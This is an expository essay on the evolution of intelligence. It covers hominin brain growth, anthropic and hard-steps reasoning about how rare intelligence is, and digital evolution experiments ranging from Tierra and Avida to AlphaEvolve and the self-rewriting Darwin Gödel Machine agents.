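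Later skulls tended to be larger than earlier ones of the same species. Once Püschel and colleagues accounted for this and for body size, later species did not have larger brains than earlier ones. The appearance of new species didn't predict brain growth either. They conclude that ordinary change within populations can explain the whole increase in brain size, and that new species kept the gains because brain size followed the larger bodies that evolved when species split.

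Brain size also increased faster within later species. The increase was slow in the early hominin *Australopithecus africanus* and fastest in Neanderthals. This is evidence against a single weak, constant pressure acting on every hominin species for millions of years. Püschel and colleagues say the acceleration fits feedback between brain size and something like culture, language or social life, but we can't tell from skulls alone which of these, if any, was involved.

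*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) instead describes long periods in which brain size stayed the same, both within regions and across the whole Old World. It argues that growth was less smooth than it should have been if social or other processes within species had driven it. Part of the disagreement comes from deciding which skulls belong to which species, because reclassifying a skull can turn growth within a species into a difference between species. Püschel and colleagues allowed for this by repeating each analysis 1,000 times with different possible dates, body weights and family trees, and by trying other ways of classifying the skulls. Their result therefore does not depend on a single classification, but it still rests on a few hundred skulls spread over millions of years.

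The evidence that the growth of hominin brain size accelerated is stronger than the evidence that it had a steady direction. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2019) compared four statistical models of hominin brain size. A model with both acceleration and a direction fitted best. It fitted clearly better than one in which brain size changed at random, but only slightly better than one with acceleration and no direction.

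### How weak selection on hominin brains was

*Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) reports that brain size increased from about 450 to between 1,350 and 1,500 cubic centimetres over three million years, roughly a tripling. At 20 years a generation, three million years is 150,000 generations.

To compare this with the rates in the earlier sections, it has to be in standard deviations. Brain volume in living people has a standard deviation of roughly 10 per cent of the average. On a logarithmic scale, a tripling is ln 3 = 1.10, and 1.10 ÷ 0.10 is 11 standard deviations. The change per generation is then:

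11 ÷ 150,000 = 0.00007 standard deviations

This is about 0.006 millilitres of brain per generation. If half of the variation in brain size was heritable, the breeder's equation gives a selection differential of about 0.00015 standard deviations, or a fiftieth of a millilitre at today's brain size. No field study could detect selection this weak.

The genetic score for education in Iceland fell by 0.03 standard deviations per generation, about 400 times as fast as hominin brain size rose. At that rate, hominin brains could have tripled in fewer than 400 generations, or about 7,300 years. So net selection for larger brains was on average extremely weak, even in one of the fastest cases of brain growth known among mammals.

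Selection may have been stronger than this at any given time if it often changed direction. Suppose brain size rose by 0.03 standard deviations in some generations and fell by 0.03 in the others. It would have tripled even if it rose in only about 501 of every 1,000 generations. A biologist who studied such a population for a few years would have found strong selection, but would have been almost as likely to find it favouring smaller brains as larger ones.

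Part of the change could be due to chance. In a population with N breeding individuals, random genetic drift over t generations typically moves the average of a trait up or down by √(h²t/N) standard deviations, if new mutations maintain variation. With a heritability (h²) of 0.5 and 10,000 breeding individuals, that is √7.5, or 2.7 standard deviations. The actual change was four times as large, so chance alone is a poor explanation. But with only 1,000 breeding individuals, drift would typically move the average by 8.7 standard deviations, so the conclusion depends on how large ancient populations were.

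These figures measure the net change in brain size, whatever caused it. If brains grew as a by-product of selection for fertility, as in González-Forero's model, direct selection on brain size may have been even weaker.

### Lineages whose brains shrank

Some animals have evolved smaller brains for their body size, which suggests that a large brain is not always an advantage. Some of the clearest examples come from islands. *Myotragus*, an extinct relative of goats, lived on Majorca without large predators and had a brain about half the size expected for its body. The extinct dwarf hippos of Madagascar had brains up to 30 per cent smaller than a mainland hippo's scaled down to the same body weight. Islands often have few predators and limited food, so a large brain may have brought these animals little benefit while using scarce energy.

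*Homo floresiensis*, a hominin about a metre tall, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until roughly 50,000 years ago. Its brain was about 430 cubic centimetres, close to a chimpanzee's, yet archaeologists have found stone tools with its remains. Its lineage lost about half of its brain volume if it descended from *Homo erectus*, but may have lost little if it descended from an earlier and smaller hominin. Researchers have not settled which ancestor it had.

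*Homo naledi*, from South Africa, had a brain of 465 to 610 cubic centimetres and was still alive about 300,000 years ago, when other hominins had brains more than twice as large. Its brain may never have grown much as the lineage evolved. Either way, both species show that hominins with small brains could survive long after large brains had evolved elsewhere.

Domestic animals usually have smaller brains than their wild relatives. A wolf's brain, for example, is about 30 per cent larger than that of a dog of similar size. Humans feed and protect domestic animals, which reduces their need for some abilities. Breeders have also mostly wanted tame animals, so the smaller brains may be a by-product of selection on temperament. Smaller brains do not show that every ability has declined, since dogs are good at some tasks that involve people.

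Human brains may have shrunk recently as well. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed nearly 1,000 fossil and modern skulls and concluded that our brains began shrinking about 3,000 years ago. Drawing a comparison with ants, they suggested that people in complex societies needed less brain tissue because they could rely on knowledge stored in the group. This resembles González-Forero and Gardner's model, in which individuals who can use a partner's skills evolve smaller brains.

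Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski disputed the finding in 2022. They pointed out that more than half of the skulls came from the past century, so few came from the period when the change was supposed to have begun. When they reanalysed the data, they found no decrease over the past 30,000 years. That removes most of the support for a sudden change 3,000 years ago, and therefore the reason to attribute it to complex societies. A slower decline is harder to rule out, because the average of 1,499 millilitres from the late Old Stone Age is about 10 per cent above a typical modern figure of 1,350. The difference could partly reflect which skulls happened to survive, or a change in body size.

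If the whole gap is real and developed over 30,000 years, human brains shrank by about one standard deviation in 1,500 generations, roughly ten times as fast as they had grown on average over the previous three million years.

### Whether large-brained species last longer

The average brain size across species could rise even if brains never grew within any species, provided large-brained species lasted longer than others. Suppose there are 100 large-brained and 100 small-brained species, no new ones appear, and in every million years 10 per cent of the large-brained species and 20 per cent of the small-brained ones die out. After ten million years, about 35 large-brained and 11 small-brained species remain, so the large-brained share has risen from 50 to 76 per cent.

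Animals that people have released in new places provide one source of evidence. In 2005 Sol and colleagues examined more than 600 bird introductions and found that species with larger brains relative to body size were more likely to establish themselves. In 2008 they found the same in more than 400 mammal introductions, even after accounting for how much effort people had put into each introduction and how many habitats the species could use. This is good evidence that large brains help in unfamiliar places, as the cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts. It is weaker evidence that they help in familiar places, where most species spend most of their existence.

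Extinctions are a more direct test. Between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, many of the world's largest mammals disappeared as the climate changed and humans spread. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 50 of these extinct species with 291 living ones. Body size was the best predictor of extinction, with the largest species the most likely to die out. Among species of a given size, those with larger brains were more likely to survive.

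The size of the difference depends heavily on the method of comparison. In a simple analysis, survivors had brains 83 per cent larger than extinct species of the same body size. The figure fell to 53 per cent when the researchers allowed for differences between orders, and to 14 per cent when they used the full family tree. The larger figures partly reflect the loss of giant sloths, giant armadillo relatives and giant marsupials, which came from small-brained groups. These animals lived mainly in South America and Australia, where extinctions were most severe and animals had no experience of human hunters, so their small brains may not have been the main reason they died out. The 14 per cent figure is the best because it is less affected by the loss of these groups, but it does not rule out other differences between surviving and extinct species.

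Dembitzer and colleagues found no difference between survivors and extinct species in how fast their brains had evolved. They infer that large brains had evolved earlier for other reasons and happened to be useful when conditions changed.

Large brains can also make a species more vulnerable to extinction, because species with large brains usually reproduce slowly. If hunters kill 10 per cent of a population each year, a species that can grow by 15 per cent a year will survive, while one that can grow by only 5 per cent will decline, however intelligent its members are. In 2016 Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues tested this on 474 living mammal species using path analysis, a statistical method that separates direct links between two factors from indirect ones. Species with larger brains for their body size had longer pregnancies, weaned their young later and had smaller litters, and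 these traits were linked to a higher risk of extinction. The researchers found no direct benefit of a large brain to offset this. Among primates, larger brains were also directly linked to higher risk.

Dembitzer and colleagues considered the same disadvantage but thought their results did not support it, since the larger-brained species had survived. However, they compared extinct species with living ones, while Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues compared living species by how threatened they are now. Many of the large, slow-breeding mammals with small brains are already extinct, so they cannot appear in a study of living species. The threats have also changed. Remembering where to find water may help an animal survive a drought, but it offers little protection when people clear its forest.

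## How often high intelligence has evolved, and what our own existence shows

Brain size rose more consistently in primates than in other mammals, but the history of one group cannot show how likely high intelligence was to evolve. To estimate that, biologists look for convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages separately evolve a similar trait. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, so Mayr concluded that they were not at all improbable. If high intelligence also evolved many times, it was probably not a fluke either.

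### Clever animals outside our own line

Three groups of animals are the usual examples.

| Animals | Complex behaviour | Last common ancestor with humans | What that ancestor already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toothed whales | Some dolphins protect their snouts with sponges while foraging, a habit they learn from their mothers | Roughly 90 to 100 million years ago | A mammal's brain, including a neocortex |
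| Crows and parrots | New Caledonian crows make hooked tools | About 320 million years ago | A vertebrate brain without a layered neocortex |
| Octopuses and their relatives | Octopuses solve puzzles, and some carry shells to hide in | More than 550 million years ago | Nerve cells and perhaps a very simple brain |

Great apes are weaker evidence that high intelligence has evolved repeatedly. Our last common ancestor with them was already a clever primate, so much of the intelligence we share with them evolved only once. Crows and parrots are also fairly close relatives among birds, so they are weaker evidence of two separate origins than crows and octopuses are.

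All these animals solve unfamiliar problems and adjust their behaviour to what they have learned. Their brains look very different but may work in similar ways. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) puts vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) in the same category because in both groups several brain systems process information in parallel and influence one another. Mammals have a layered neocortex and birds have clusters of cells instead, but Barron and colleagues think these structures probably have equivalent functions.

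In his 2003 book *Life's Solution*, the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argued that evolution repeatedly converges on the same workable solutions, and that something like human intelligence was therefore to be expected on a planet like ours.

### Technology has arisen only once

Mayr accepted that ravens, parrots, porpoises and monkeys have some intelligence, but argued in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996) that it is a very big step from that to the intelligence that founds a civilisation. He estimated that as many as 50 billion species had lived on Earth, and only one had taken that step. He thought that either natural selection does not favour high intelligence or it is extraordinarily difficult to acquire. Lineweaver likewise argues that human-like intelligence is not a convergent feature of evolution.

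Even if Mayr's figure is right, a planet like Earth could be likely to produce a civilisation. If each species has a one in 50 billion chance of founding one, a planet with 50 billion species has a 63 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. Sagan similarly replied that if we can extrapolate from Earth at all, we should expect other planets to have enormous numbers of species too, and at least one of them to develop technology. If we cannot extrapolate from a single planet, we cannot use Mayr's figure to judge other planets. Sagan added that there may be many routes to a species that builds radio telescopes, each unlikely but with a substantial combined probability.

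Isolated continents are a better test than a count of species, because animals there evolved without competition from our ancestors. Australia's marsupials evolved in isolation for tens of millions of years. Monkeys reached South America more than 30 million years ago, and their descendants include capuchins, which crack nuts with stones. Neither continent produced a technological species of its own. This is evidence that technological species do not evolve quickly wherever there are mammals, but a few continents are too small a sample to show that such species are extremely rare.

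In his 2020 book *Contingency and Convergence*, the philosopher Russell Powell distinguishes complex minds, which have evolved independently in several lineages, from cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what earlier ones learned. Sagan pointed out that chimpanzees and bonobos make tools for future use. But no chimpanzee tool depends on centuries of improvements, as a radio telescope does. The animals in the table are therefore good evidence that complex minds evolve repeatedly, but much weaker evidence about technology.

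### Why our existence says so little

Intelligence evolved on the only inhabited planet we know, but this doesn't show that it was likely to evolve. The evidence is subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises here because observers always find themselves on a planet that has observers, however rare such planets are.

Suppose there are a trillion Earth-like planets. If intelligence evolves on one in ten of them, 100 billion planets have observers. If it evolves on one in a billion, 1,000 do. In both cases, every observer finds that intelligence evolved on their own planet, because planets where it did not evolve have no observers. An observer who knows only that intelligence evolved on their planet therefore cannot tell which case is true.

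Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, derive this result from probability theory. They imagine a reasoner called Alice and ask two questions. The first is how likely it is that somebody with exactly Alice's memories exists. If there are M observers and each has a tiny chance ε of having those memories, the answer is about εM. The second is how likely it is that a random choice among all M observers would pick Alice, and the answer is 1/M. Multiplying the two gives:

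εM × 1/M = ε

The number of observers cancels out, provided there is at least one, which leaves the probability that any observers exist. If there are N suitable planets and each has a probability p of producing observers, that probability is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a million planets, it is practically 1 whether p is one in ten or one in a thousand, so Alice's existence does not favour either value. If p is one in a billion, the probability that any observers exist falls to 0.001. Her existence is therefore evidence against values of p much smaller than 1/N. Since the universe may contain a vast number of suitable planets, p could still be tiny.

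Some philosophers would keep only the first factor, εM. They accept the self-indication assumption, which says we should favour a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it implies. In the example with a trillion planets, our existence would then favour the higher probability by 100 million to one. But the same rule would make us almost certain that the universe is enormous or infinite before we looked through a telescope, which most people find hard to accept.

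*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) disputes the selection effect by comparing the origin of life with a person's conception. It asks what your existence shows about whether your parents were using contraception. Your existence is evidence that they weren't, because couples who don't use it have more children. But this inference works because some couples use contraception and others don't, so most people come from those who don't. With life, we want to know whether it starts easily on Earth-like planets in general. If it is hard for life to start on all of them, every observer still comes from a planet where it did.

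### Why octopuses are better evidence than apes

The selection effect applies to everything our existence required. Our ancestors had to evolve nerve cells, backbones and the intelligence of early apes, so we would find these in our past however improbable they were. Our existence didn't require octopuses, so if intelligence like theirs were extraordinarily hard to evolve, we would expect to find ourselves on a planet without it.

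A second origin can therefore rule out very low probabilities, which a first one cannot. If an evolutionary change typically takes 1,000 billion years, the chance that it happens again in another lineage within half a billion years is about one in 2,000. Multicellular life evolved more than 40 times, so it can't have been as unlikely as that.

How much an animal's intelligence can tell us about the evolution of our own depends on when its line split from ours. Dolphins show that large brains can evolve from an early mammal's brain, but not how hard it was for mammals to evolve. Octopuses show how easily intelligence can evolve from a much simpler nervous system. In slides on the subject, Shulman gives three interpretations of the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants. Human-level intelligence may evolve relatively easily. It may instead require a hard step beyond the level those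 animals reached. Or the ancestor we share with them may have had an unusually extensible type of nervous system, without which we would not exist. In that case, octopuses benefited from the same luck as we did.

The animal cases also don't account for luck that affected the whole planet. If Earth's climate was unusually stable, for example, octopuses and crows benefited from that too. Their intelligence is therefore evidence about how often intelligence evolves on a planet as favourable as ours, but not about how many such planets there are.

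### Hard steps and the timing of our arrival

We may learn more from how long intelligence took to evolve than from the fact that it evolved. Life on Earth took about four billion years to produce us, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in about another billion. Evolution and the ageing of stars are unrelated, so there is no obvious reason for them to take similar amounts of time. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed an explanation.

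Carter compared the time that evolution typically needs to produce observers with how long a star can support life. If evolution typically needed much less time than that, we should have appeared far earlier. If it needed about the same, that would be a remarkable coincidence. Carter therefore concluded that it typically needs much longer. On this view, most planets run out of time before observers evolve, and the few with observers are those where evolution happened to be quick enough.

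On this view, our evolution included one or more hard steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter calls a step hard if it is "against the odds within the allowed time". Suppose a planet is habitable for five billion years and there are two hard steps, one typically taking 100 billion years and the other 10,000 billion. Almost no planet completes both, but on those that do, each step takes about a third of the five billion years on average, even though one is 100 times as hard as the other. This is because five billion years is so short compared with either waiting time that each step is about equally likely to happen at any moment in that period.

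With n hard steps, the average time left after the last one is the habitable period divided by n + 1. If Earth is habitable for complex life for 5.2 billion years, one step would leave 2.6 billion years and four would leave 1.04 billion, close to the roughly one billion we seem to have. Carter first proposed only one or two hard steps because he thought life had far longer left. Later estimates include one of four steps and another of five or six, and one analysis could not rule out 12. The timing is therefore a poor guide to how many hard steps there were.

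Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, fixed the number of steps instead and estimated how long each typically takes. They began with possible waiting times ranging from about as long as a bacterium takes to divide to ten billion billion years, and gave each tenfold range equal weight. They then updated these weights using when each step occurred on Earth, and corrected for our being unable to observe Earth failing to produce intelligence. The table shows how much weight they gave, before and after the update, to waiting times that would give a planet like ours more than a 1 per cent chance of producing intelligence.

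| Steps included | Before using the dates | After using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 42% | 2.6% |
| Also complex cells with a nucleus | 27% | 0.2% |
| Also sexual reproduction | 18% | 0.03% |

These percentages depend heavily on the range of waiting times the researchers started with. The dates are good evidence against very short waits, but they cannot distinguish long ones from extremely long ones. As a rough illustration, suppose that for a single step the dates rule out waits below three billion years, and that each tenfold range above that is equally plausible. A wait of up to 500 billion years gives at least a 1 per cent chance of success in five billion years. Waits that short get only about 23 per cent of the weight if the range extends to ten billion billion years, but about 88 per cent if it stops at 1,000 billion years.

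Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the upper limit is arbitrary, but argue that it would have to be unreasonably low to reverse their conclusion. With three steps, for example, even a limit as low as about 40 billion years would put only 10 per cent of the weight on a better than one-in-ten chance of intelligence. Their argument is persuasive for a step that might have needed an extremely rare combination of changes, as they think the origin of life might have, but less so for one that selection could have built up gradually.

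The astronomer David Kipping reached a milder conclusion, finding odds of only 3 to 2 that intelligence rarely emerges, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on Intelligent Life in the Universe* (2020). He also found that life's early appearance on Earth makes a quick origin at least three times as likely as a slow one. Brewer and colleagues conclude that this early start, which Sagan had used to argue that life begins easily, does not rule out a very low probability of life beginning. If later steps are slow, observers will mostly live on planets where life began early, so they will usually see an early start even if life rarely begins.

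Carter's model also leads to a prediction astronomers can test. The chance of completing four hard steps rises with the fourth power of the time available, so doubling the time makes success 16 times as likely. Small red stars can last a trillion years, roughly 100 times as long as the Sun. If their planets were as suitable for life as Earth, nearly all observers should live on them, and it would be surprising that we don't. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that something makes these planets at least 10,000 times less habitable.

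### Whether Earth was ready any earlier

Carter ruled out fast evolution partly because he could not think of a reason why our arrival would have been delayed. The geobiologist Daniel Mills and three colleagues give a reason in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025). They point out that for most of Earth's history there was too little oxygen for humans to breathe.

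People can live permanently only where the air has at least 53 to 59 per cent as much oxygen as today's air at sea level. Oxygen probably did not stay above that level until 420 to 400 million years ago, so the atmosphere has been suitable for us for only about the last 9 per cent of Earth's history. On this account, we arrived late because conditions became suitable late, and none of the steps in our evolution had to be improbable.

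Hard-steps researchers usually pick candidate steps that seem to have happened only once, such as the origin of complex cells. Mills and colleagues reply that a likely event can also look unique. The first lineage to make a change may take the resources a second would need. It may also destroy the conditions that made the change possible, as early life did when it filled the air with oxygen. Humans may have had a similar effect on Neanderthals and other hominins.

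Other origins may also have disappeared without a trace. The ancestors of plants took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same about 100 million years ago. It has at most three known photosynthetic relatives, while there are more than half a million species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the event had happened twice.

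Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested the effect of oxygen in their own model by making the last two steps impossible until there was enough oxygen. This made fast evolution more plausible, but they still put over 60 per cent of the probability on waiting times that would give a planet less than one chance in a trillion of producing intelligence. As before, this figure depends on how wide a range of waiting times they started with.

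If the air first had enough oxygen for intelligent life 400 million years ago and Earth stays habitable for another billion years, we arrived 29 per cent of the way through the suitable period. With one hard step in that period, the chance of arriving this early would be 29 per cent. With two, it would be 0.29², or about 8 per cent, and with four it would be less than 1 per cent. The timing therefore gives no reason to think there were several hard steps after oxygen rose, but it is compatible with one, such as the evolution of language.

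Oxygen cannot explain why life began when it did, and its own rise may have been improbable. Mills and colleagues accept that their account works only if changes like the rise of oxygen were themselves likely. They suggest a way to test the hard-steps model, which they do not claim to have disproved. If there are no hard steps, astronomers should find that oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. If oxygen is rare even on planets with signs of life, at least one step towards it was probably hard.

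### Whether some forms of cognition must come first

Intelligence could also have come late because it had to evolve in stages. Barron and colleagues identify five designs of nervous system, each making new kinds of cognition possible.

- *Decentralised.* Jellyfish and their relatives have a net of nerve cells and no brain. They can get used to a repeated stimulus, and some can learn simple associations.
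- *Centralised.* Flatworms have a simple brain that combines information from different senses and controls the whole body.
- *Recurrent.* In insects, signals loop back to earlier stages of processing. A signal can therefore stay active for a while, which lets the animal connect events that are separated in time.
- *Laminated.* Vertebrates and cephalopods have several looping systems that work in parallel, so they can model the consequences of an action over different timescales before taking it.
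- *Reflective.* Humans can represent and change how their own brains carry out a task, for instance by following spoken instructions.

Evolution can't plan ahead, so later benefits don't explain why any of these designs first appeared. Barron and colleagues suggest that each one initially did the same work as the design before it, but more efficiently. Reusing a circuit through loops, for example, can take less energy than adding more layers of cells. The new design then happened to make other abilities possible. They also stress that later designs are not better in general. A nematode worm can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal.

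If this account is right, selection for planning could not have given a jellyfish's descendants a crow's abilities until they had evolved a different kind of nervous system. That would explain part of the delay without assuming any single improbable step. The laminated design does not look like a hard step, because vertebrates and cephalopods seem to have evolved it separately. We have no such evidence for the reflective design, which Barron and colleagues describe only in humans.

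The evidence for the sequence comes mainly from comparing living animals. It shows which abilities occur with which kinds of nervous system, but does not rule out that an ability could have evolved with a simpler one. Barron and colleagues call their explanations of how each design arose speculative, and offer them as hypotheses for others to test.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that language was a special kind of hard step, because a code and its interpreter are useless without each other and so have to develop together. They see the same difficulty in the origin of the genetic code, since cells build the machinery that reads their genes from instructions in those genes. These two steps are close to the two that Carter first suggested, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain. The difficulty also resembles the long delay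 in Gavrilets and Vose's simulations, where the ability to learn strategies and the capacity to store them were useless without each other.

Prokopenko and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical analysis of how signals and responses can evolve together. In this analysis, populations can reach a shared code only by a narrow path, and small disturbances push them off it. They present this as a conjecture and do not estimate how often a population would reach one. Early language may also have been easier to evolve than their account implies, if a few words or gestures were useful to people who could guess what a companion meant.

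## Experiments that evolve programs and AI agents

Biologists can't rerun the history of life on Earth to see how often language or a planning brain would evolve again, but researchers can rerun the evolution of computer programs. They start many populations from the same ancestor, record every birth, death and mutation, and decide what gets a program copied more often. These programs are much simpler than animals, so we can learn more from the experiments about how selection works in general than about brains.

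### Short programs that copy faster

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes an early experiment of this kind, run on a simulated computer called Tierra. Tierra had room for 60,000 instructions, the basic commands that make up a program. Ray put in one program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. Copying used processor time, which served as the programs' energy, and memory, which served as their living space. When the memory was about 80 per cent full, Tierra began deleting programs, usually older ones and those that made more errors. Random copying errors produced mutants.

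One such error changes the marker at the start of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant then measures its own length as 45 instructions and copies only those, so its offspring have no copying routine. They can still reproduce because Tierra lets programs run one another's code, though not overwrite it. Ray called these short programs parasites because they depend on the copying routines of longer programs nearby.

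Parasites spread because the settings favoured short programs. In Tierra, the processor time that a program gets per turn is proportional to its length L raised to a power p. If copying takes time in proportion to length, the rate at which a program copies itself is proportional to:

L^p ÷ L = L^(p − 1)

When p is 0, every program gets the same amount of time, and a 45-instruction program copies itself about 1.8 times as often as an 80-instruction one (80 ÷ 45). When p is 1, length makes no difference. When p is 2, the longer program copies itself about 1.8 times as often as the shorter one.

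Whether programs grew or shrank depended on this setting. When it favoured short programs, small parasites multiplied, and in later runs some programs that could copy themselves without help shrank to 22 instructions. These needed 146 processor steps to make a copy, while the ancestor needed 839 to make its first. When the setting favoured long programs, they usually grew to several hundred instructions, and in one run to more than 23,000. When it favoured neither, programs stayed near 80 instructions for a long time and then jumped to between 400 and 800.

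The parasites did not completely replace their hosts, the longer programs. When hosts became scarce, most parasites could not find a copying routine within reach and died, which let the hosts recover. Some 79-instruction hosts evolved resistance, and a 51-instruction parasite evolved a way around it. Hyper-parasites then evolved that captured the parasites' processor time, used it to copy themselves, and drove the parasites to extinction. Their 61-instruction successors could reproduce only next to similar programs, and 27-instruction cheats exploited this cooperation.

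Programs in Tierra kept adapting to their rivals, as in the arms race of the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, but the result was mostly shorter programs. Such an arms race therefore need not make rivals more complex, although length is only a rough guide to complexity. For example, one very long run produced a 36-instruction program whose loop copied three instructions per pass instead of one, a technique that human programmers also use. But a program in Tierra could benefit only by copying itself more efficiently or by exploiting its neighbours, so there was little reason for other abilities to evolve.

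### Rewards for simpler steps

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, rewarded programs for doing more than copying themselves. In their software, Avida, a program gets energy in proportion to its length, which removes much of the advantage of being short. It gets more energy if it performs any of nine logical operations on strings of 32 ones and zeros. The hardest, called EQU, compares two strings, giving a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ.

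The simplest operations doubled a program's energy supply, and EQU multiplied it by 32. These rewards multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine operations got 2^25, or about 34 million, times as much energy as one of the same length that performed none. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but could not perform any of the operations. The population then evolved for as long as the original program would have taken to go through nearly 16,000 generations.

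| Operations that earned energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the eight simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more programs, with an average of 21.5 million different programs compared with 12.2 million in the populations where all nine operations earned energy.

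The intermediate rewards mattered so much because they let selection spread each mutation before the next one occurred. Suppose an ability needs five particular mutations, and each occurs in one copy in 1,000. All five occur together in one copy in a million billion. But if each mutation is rewarded, the five can accumulate in about 5,000 copies, plus the time each one needs to spread. Gavrilets and Vose's simulated males had to wait thousands of generations for the same reason.

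No particular simpler operation was essential, because each of the eight was missing from the immediate parent of the first EQU program in at least one of the 23 successful populations. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, 111 steps led to EQU, of which 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU cut the program's fitness by more than half, yet when the researchers undid that mutation in the program that performed EQU, it could no longer do so.

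Lenski and colleagues expected readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the simpler operations. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, so the experiment tests what the theory claims. This is a good answer to people who doubt that mutation and selection can build anything complex. It does not show how often such stages occur in nature on the way to high intelligence, because the researchers provided them in Avida. Even with these stages, more than half of the populations never evolved EQU. EQU is also a fixed operation, so a program that performs it has not gained any ability to learn.

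### Neural complexity with and without selection

Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, used Polyworld, a simulated world where agents controlled by small neural networks look for food, fight and mate. These agents do learn, because the connections in their networks change with experience. The researchers wanted to know whether selection drives the networks to become more complex or complexity rises passively, as in Gould's example of the drunk and the wall.

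Each simulation ran twice. In the first run, agents lived, reproduced and died normally. In the second, births and deaths happened at the same times as in the first, but the computer chose at random which agents reproduced and which died. The two runs therefore had the same population sizes and similar numbers of mutations, but only the first had natural selection. Palaeontologists can't make this comparison because they have no record of a world without selection.

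The researchers measured complexity from the activity of the networks:

C = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | rest)

H(X) is the amount of information in the activity of the whole network. H(xᵢ | rest) is the amount of information in unit i's activity that can't be predicted from the rest of the network. C is H(X) minus the sum of H(xᵢ | rest) over all the units. Take three units that are each on or off half the time. If they are independent, C is 3 − 3 = 0 bits. If they always do the same thing, C is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If two are independent and the third is on only when those two differ, C is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. C is therefore highest when units do different things but still depend on one another.

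Yaeger and his co-authors ran ten such pairs for 30,000 time steps, or about 400 generations. For the first 4,000 steps, complexity rose significantly faster with selection than without it. The first agents could not reproduce fast enough to keep their numbers up, so the population had to improve or die out. Complexity then levelled off in the runs with selection. The runs without selection had overtaken them by about step 7,000 and stayed ahead to the end, with an average complexity of about 0.33 compared with 0.275.

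Yaeger and colleagues explain that once behaviour was "good enough", most further changes made it worse, so selection kept the networks as they were. Without selection, the networks kept changing until chance had mixed their genes thoroughly. Average complexity can therefore rise a long way without selection, as Gould argued. In three of the ten runs with selection, complexity levelled off and then rose again after step 20,000, apparently because a better behaviour had appeared.

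The researchers expect a richer world with more ways to survive to favour more complex networks, but they did not test this. They also suggest that trends driven in opposite directions in different species could add up to a trend that looks passive across the whole tree of life. That would fit the mixed fossil record of mammal brains.

### Programs that a language model rewrites

Engineers now use variation and selection to improve working software. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, replaces random mutation with large language models, which are AI systems that are trained on huge amounts of text and can write computer code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, a first program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each new version. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps.

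1. It takes programs from its collection and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs and scores the new versions.
4. Correct versions with high scores go into the collection, from which AlphaEvolve draws the next programs.

AlphaEvolve keeps a variety of programs, for example by dividing them into separate populations or by keeping good programs of different lengths. If it kept only the best program, it could get stuck with one that no small change improves.

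*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve has optimised data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication code and computer circuit designs, among other things. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve has also found new mathematical constructions. Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source one that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method does not depend on one company's private software.

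AlphaEvolve's success is weaker evidence than Avida's about what blind evolution can do. Mutations in Avida are random, so most are harmful or make no difference. AlphaEvolve's changes are much more likely to be useful, because they come from a language model that has learned from a great deal of code that people wrote.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used selection to improve AI agents that write software. Each agent consists of a language model and the code that gives the model tools and organises its work. The agents can rewrite this code, but the model never changes.

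The experiment began with one simple agent and ran for 80 rounds. In each round, the system picked a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examined records of its own test results, proposed an improvement and wrote it into a copy of its code. The new agent then attempted 10 programming tasks, and more if it did well. The system kept every new agent that ran and could still edit code, even if it scored poorly.

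Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains problems from real software projects, and Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages. For SWE-bench, the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model that is now well out of date.

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, tasks used for selection | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used for selection | 14.0% | 38.0% |
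| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
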